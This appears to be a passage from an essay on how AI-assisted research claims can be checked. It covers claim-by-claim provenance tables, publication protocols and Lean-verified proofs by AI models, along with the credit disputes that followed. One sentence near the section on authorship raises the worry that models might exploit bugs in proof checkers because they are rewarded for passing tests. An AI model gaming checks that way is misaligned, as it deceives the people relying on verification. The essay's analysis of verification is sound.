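If a signature is weak evidence of checking, authors could publish better evidence. Mohiyeddini proposes an "AI Provenance Passport" in *Beyond 'We Used ChatGPT'*, a structured statement of AI use that is more detailed where the risks are higher. Lu, Karanjai and colleagues (2026) propose in *Rethinking Publication* to certify the quality of the knowledge separately from the human contribution, so that a largely automated paper could be certified for quality without anyone pretending to have written it. Neither the passport nor the certification would necessarily show which claims somebody had checked against a source.

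A claim-by-claim statement would. For a paper on Drug X it might look like this:

| Claim | Checked by | How | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X cut relapse by a third over six months | First author | Compared with the trial's results table | Supported |
| The effect was similar in severe disease | Second author | Read the full trial report | Unsupported; removed |
| Older drugs of this type often cause nausea | Nobody | — | Kept from the model's draft |

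The last row is the most useful to a reader and the one authors would be most tempted to leave out. A list of every claim in a paper would be very long, so authors would have to limit it to the claims their conclusions depend on.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes a fuller procedure for work that software can test. The researcher fixes the wording of each claim before any test runs, so that nobody can later replace it with an easier one. An auditor, which may be another AI, then compares what the software tested with what the researcher claimed. If a script leaves out some of the patients, it may run without errors and give a correct answer for a different group from the one in the claim. The auditor would label that result "statement-changed", one of five possible verdicts. A person decides what to do about each mismatch and which reading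 of an ambiguous claim the researcher meant.

Their procedure ends with a report of which decisions came from the human and which from the AI. Publishing the prompts and logs as well would let readers see whether the model searched for a source or wrote from memory. But a chat log cannot show that the author later opened the trial report, because that happens outside the chat. Logs are also long and may contain confidential data or unpublished ideas.

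*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes storing each claim separately from its evidence and from the results of any checks. If a later check contradicts a claim, the original claim stays in the log beside the new result. This would help readers trace a correction, but the paper describes such a record as "not a guarantee of truth".

Automatic reference checks at submission are much easier to introduce. The British Educational Research Association told Grove that the Wiley platform it uses already screens submissions for referencing errors, and 70.2% of respondents to Xu's survey strongly supported automated checks. Such checks are worthwhile in themselves because they keep fabricated citations out of the record. But they also make fabricated citations lose their value as a warning sign faster, because authors can run the same software,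 replace whatever it flags and submit the paper without having read any of the sources.

The protocol that Tiltack and colleagues published in September 2026 deals with a different failure, in which an author approves one version of a text and publishes another. Suppose that an author checks and approves a claim, and an editing tool then rewords it and drops a limitation. The evidence and the approval are both genuine, but they belong to the earlier version. To prevent this, the protocol requires six checks on the exact version to be published:

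- The evidence for each claim is present and belongs to this version.
- The required analyses and their output files are present.
- The record states whether each required measurement took place.
- An authorised person has approved this version.
- The page that readers see shows the recorded limitations and status.
- Later challenges, corrections and withdrawals remain linked to the publication.

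Each check ends in a pass, a specific failure or a finding that nobody can verify the point. A permit requires a pass on every check and allows one act of publication. If the text changes materially, the author needs a new approval.

Tiltack and colleagues tested the logic of these rules on ten small formal models, covering 110,764 permitted states in total. They also tried 76 deliberately unsafe configurations, each of which produced the expected violation or exposed a known blind spot. They have not tested the protocol in a newsroom or at a journal, and do not know how often outdated approvals cause problems in practice. No outside team has shown that it can build a compatible system from the specification alone.

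Even a perfect implementation would not establish that a claim is true, that the research is good or that readers are right to rely on it. In the paper's words, human authorization "records responsibility, not truth". The paper cites another study in which a checking system already in use accepted 291 of 302 answers labelled as unsupported. The protocol would bind such mistaken approvals to the right text without correcting them. It would also have made Hullman's friend approve their paper again after the model reformatted the references, but the friend was rushing to meet a deadline and might have approved it unread. Unless the evidence check covered the added reference, the record would then show a valid approval of a paper that cites a non-existent work.

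## What standing does output have when it can be checked without trusting its source?

To check a model's prose, someone has to read the sources, and readers then have to trust that person. In mathematics, readers can avoid this if the proof is written in a formal language. A program called a proof checker can then verify every step, and the result is the same whoever wrote the proof.

### A five-page paper by Claude

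On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper with its model Claude as the only author, a byline that arXiv and most journals forbid. The paper settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on since the 1930s.

The problem is about linear operators, which do in infinitely many dimensions what matrices do in finitely many. If an operator rotates ordinary space about an axis, every point on the axis stays on it, so the axis is an invariant subspace. The zero vector alone and the whole space are trivial invariant subspaces. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where vectors have lengths and angles as in ordinary geometry, also has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. A closed subspace contains the limit of any converging sequence of its vectors. Live Science's *A 79-year-old mathematician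 may have just solved an infinite dimension puzzle* explains that in the 1970s Per Enflo constructed an operator with no such subspace, but on a Banach space, a more general kind of space that need not have angles. Claude constructed such an operator on a Hilbert space, so the answer is no.

According to Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, an unreleased research version of Claude found the argument on 14 November. Claude started with finite-dimensional spaces and built an operator from blocks, then moved to infinitely many dimensions and showed that a closed invariant subspace would lead to a contradiction. The idea of using blocks came from an October paper by OpenAI on a related problem, but Claude linked them differently. Mathematicians at Anthropic confirmed the argument and helped improve its presentation. The company also published a formal version in the proof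 language Lean and described how that version differs from the paper.

Anthropic's mathematicians are competent, but they work for a company that gains from the result. Because Anthropic published the code, outsiders could check the proof themselves. Go Check Yourself repeated the check within four days, and describes it in *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). The auditors rebuilt the proof from its 3,753 lines of Lean, using the same software versions as Anthropic but none of its scripts. Three checkers written in different programming languages all accepted it. The proof depends on 55,855 definitions, theorems and other items, but on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. When the auditors withheld one of those axioms as a test, the checker correctly rejected the proof.

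### What a proof checker establishes

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that somebody has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, this works roughly as follows:

1. The author defines the objects involved and states the theorem.
2. The author writes a proof in which every step applies a rule of logic, an axiom, a definition or a theorem that Lean has already checked. Proofs for human readers skip obvious steps, but Lean needs all of them, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* points out.
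3. The kernel, the small part of Lean that does the checking, goes through the steps and rejects the proof if any of them fails.
4. Lean lists the axioms that the proof depends on, so that readers can see whether the author assumed anything extra.

A proof that passes the checker shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions. Producing such a proof used to take a lot of work because people had to write out all the steps. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Hales reports that its AI generated the 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

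Checkers can have faults too. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, mentions in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) that Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind of fault that could let a false theorem through. Running several checkers helps because separately written programs are unlikely to share a bug.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* observes that anyone can check a Lean proof by machine instead of taking a company's word for the mathematics. This holds in principle, but checking a large proof takes a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The auditors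 of Claude's much shorter proof needed only a PC.

### Is it the right theorem?

A checker cannot tell whether the formal statement says what the paper says, so people have to compare the two. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would reject any attempt to prove it. A mistake that makes a statement true but easier to prove than intended is more dangerous, because a proof of it will pass. If Claude's formal statement had allowed any Banach space, for example, the checkers might have approved a result that Enflo had already published in 1987.

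The auditors therefore traced every term in the statement back to its definition and rewrote the theorem using only definitions from mathlib, Lean's main library, to which more than 700 people have contributed. They confirmed that the theorem concerns Hilbert spaces. They also deleted the condition that the subspace be closed, and the proof no longer passed. This was correct, because without that condition every operator T on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a nontrivial invariant subspace, which makes the theorem false. For any nonzero vector x, the finite linear combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on form an invariant subspace. This subspace contains x, so it is more than the zero vector, and it is not the whole space, because finite combinations of a countable list of vectors cannot fill an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space.

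Readers can also compare the statement with one that other people wrote before there was a proof to tailor it to. Google DeepMind's *Invariant Subspace Problem*, part of a collection of open problems in Lean, is one example.

For other results the comparison is harder or has not yet been made. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The formal statement relies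 on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it. That is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false, but a proof would not reveal a mistake that made the theorem easier.

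Before release, five experts examined OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. A proof checker could not have detected the original weakness, because the first version's proof contained no error.

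### Does it matter who wrote the proof?

Philosophers were discussing computer proofs long before language models. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. For part of the proof, they used a computer to check well over a thousand arrangements of regions, far more than a person could work through by hand. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, Thomas Tymoczko (1979) argued that accepting this result changed what mathematicians mean by proof. Earlier proofs were surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could go through the whole argument and see that it worked. Because the four-colour proof was not surveyable, belief in it depended partly on evidence that the machine was reliable, which is a matter for engineers and physicists.

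Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. At first Simon publishes ordinary proofs, but later he only announces results, and the others accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better reasons to trust computers.

A company that announced a theorem but kept the proof to itself would be asking readers to trust it as they would Simon, the mathematician in Tymoczko's thought experiment whose results are accepted on his word. A formal proof requires much less trust. Readers must still trust a checker and the hardware it runs on, so Tymoczko is right that their belief in the theorem is partly empirical. But they have tested the checker on thousands of other proofs, and they can replace it with another, which nobody could do with Simon.

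Tyler Burge (1998), in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds*, argued against Tymoczko that a person could know a theorem from a computer's output without that knowledge being empirical. He held that people are entitled to accept an intelligible message that presents something as true, unless they have a stronger reason for doubt, because such messages normally come from a rational source. A mathematician needs eyes to read a colleague's proof, but facts about eyesight are not among the reasons for believing the theorem. Burge thought that facts about a computer could play the same background role.

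This default helps less with a language model's informal proof, because readers know that models make mistakes, which gives them the stronger reason for doubt that Burge allows for. Three of the papers that OpenAI released without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Once a checker passes a proof, most of that doubt is gone, and it hardly matters whether Burge or Tymoczko better explains why people may believe the result.

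The invariant subspace problem shows how little an author's reputation counts when a proof can be checked. In 2023 Enflo, the leading authority on the question, posted a paper arguing that every operator on a Hilbert space does have a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Charles Neville posted another with the same conclusion. Anyone who had to choose between Enflo's word and a chatbot's would have chosen Enflo's. But as Go Check Yourself points out, both papers must be wrong unless Lean or the library's definitions contain a fault.

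The author's identity still affects how much checking a proof needs. Buzzard recommends extra tests for AI-generated code, and some people worry that models will exploit bugs in a checker because developers reward them for passing tests. It also matters who did the checking, because most readers will not run the code themselves. In 2016, Yuen proved part of a theorem in quantum information. When OpenAI's AI proved the rest, Yuen presumed the proof correct in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, noting that there was "supposedly" a Lean version. That remark is testimony about a check, as is the audit of Claude's proof for anyone who doesn't repeat it. The site's index names the audit's author only as Sonny. But a false report of this kind would be risky, since anybody with the code could expose it in an afternoon, whereas a false report that 200 patients took part in a trial could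 survive for years.

### What a checked proof leaves out

Checking a result does not show where its ideas came from. Douglas and colleagues accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof but found that it did not properly credit the earlier work its construction rests on, which they could tell only because they knew the field. Similar complaints have followed other results. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach that OpenAI's model used to show that a smooth fluid can develop a singularity, and Córdoba told Scientific American that they were "a little bit in shock". The number theorist Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), found it unfortunate that others had to reverse-engineer some examples found by Claude to learn that they used work by Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun.

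Missing credit doesn't make a theorem less certain, but readers cannot find the earlier papers, which may explain the idea better, and they may overestimate what the model did unaided. Developers can help by publishing more than the proof. When Claude improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis in August, Anthropic (2026) released detailed transcripts of its work along with the paper and the formal version. Specialists can search them for borrowed ideas, but the transcripts will not show what the model absorbed in training.

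Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that in July an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, and that other people had verified it by the next morning. The conjecture says that a map given by polynomials can be reversed if a certain determinant is a nonzero constant. To confirm a counterexample, one only has to compute the determinant and find two points that the map sends to the same place. A computer can do this very quickly, but the calculation doesn't show how anyone could have thought of the map. Roytburg asks how much a solution is worth if nobody understands how the AI found it.

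Some proofs are also too long for anybody to read. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, he released millions of lines of Lean but no written paper, because the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 100 pages a day, reading it would take almost seven years, which makes it unsurveyable in the way Tymoczko described. Claude's five pages are short enough to survey, and by 6 December the mathematician Cătălin Badea had published a step-by-step explanation of them.

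Shorter papers can also be hard to read. In August, Alpöge announced a result about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere and released a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. Quanta Magazine quotes the Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid, who finds the paper very poorly written.

 

Once a checker has passed a proof, poor writing is less of a reason to doubt the result, but it still makes the result harder to build on, and this is true of formal proofs too. *Introduction to Lean* (Tanimoto, 2026) quotes guidelines stating that AI code written without an expert's supervision falls short of mathlib's standards "by a large margin". A proof can be correct without meeting those standards, which cover generality, maintainability and fit with the rest of the library.

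The Yang–Mills committee had to decide what to do with material it had not yet assessed. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that mathematicians objected while the committee withheld OpenAI's 1,147-page text. On 25 November the committee released everything it had left, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it knew of, though it still thinks a short, fixed delay is useful. The label means readers should treat the text as an unverified draft, whatever the standing of the people who released it.

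### An enzyme system that two groups found

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them (The Irish Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence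 really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

Anyone with the DNA sequences can confirm that the pattern exists and search for it in other genomes. Finding out what the enzymes do takes laboratory work, and in early October nobody knew. The Copenhagen team could use dated drafts and chats to show what it knew and when. But outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for what went into Claude's training, who could read the transcripts and how much people steered the agents.

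These questions matter for more than credit, because the two groups' agreement adds little support if one group's idea reached the other through a chatbot. If the result were a formal proof, a leak would be just as unfair to the first group, but it would not make the theorem any less certain.

### How far different claims can be checked

The table orders claims by how far an outsider can settle them without trusting the author, starting with the most checkable.

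| Kind of claim | Example | What an outsider can do | What still rests on trust or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | No closed invariant subspace exists for this operator | Run a checker and read the statement | The checker, and the match between statement and problem |
| Runnable code | This script gives a one-third fall in relapse | Run it and read it | Whether it computes the right thing |
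| Reanalysis of shared data | The trial's data show a one-third fall | Repeat the analysis or try another | That the data are genuine and complete |
| Experiment | Drug X cuts relapse by a third | Run another trial | What happened in the first trial |
| Literature summary | Trials of similar drugs agree | Read the sources and search for others | Which studies matter and how to weigh them |
| Interpretation | Doctors should try Drug X first | Examine the argument | Much of the conclusion |

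Literature summaries rank below experiments because no single test can show that a summary left out nothing important, whereas a new trial can contradict an old one outright. The ranking does not depend on how much work a check takes. Reading a summary's sources takes far less work than running a trial, and it can settle whether each sentence matches its source. Some experiments, such as a study of patients during one epidemic, are almost impossible to repeat, and a well-documented summary may then be easier to assess.

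Authors can often make a claim easier to check. For a claim about relapse, they can publish the patients' anonymised data and, better still, the script that produced the figure. A model can prepare both in minutes, and readers can test them whether or not they trust the model. But a model cannot produce anything comparable to show that the patients existed, so that claim still needs a witness.
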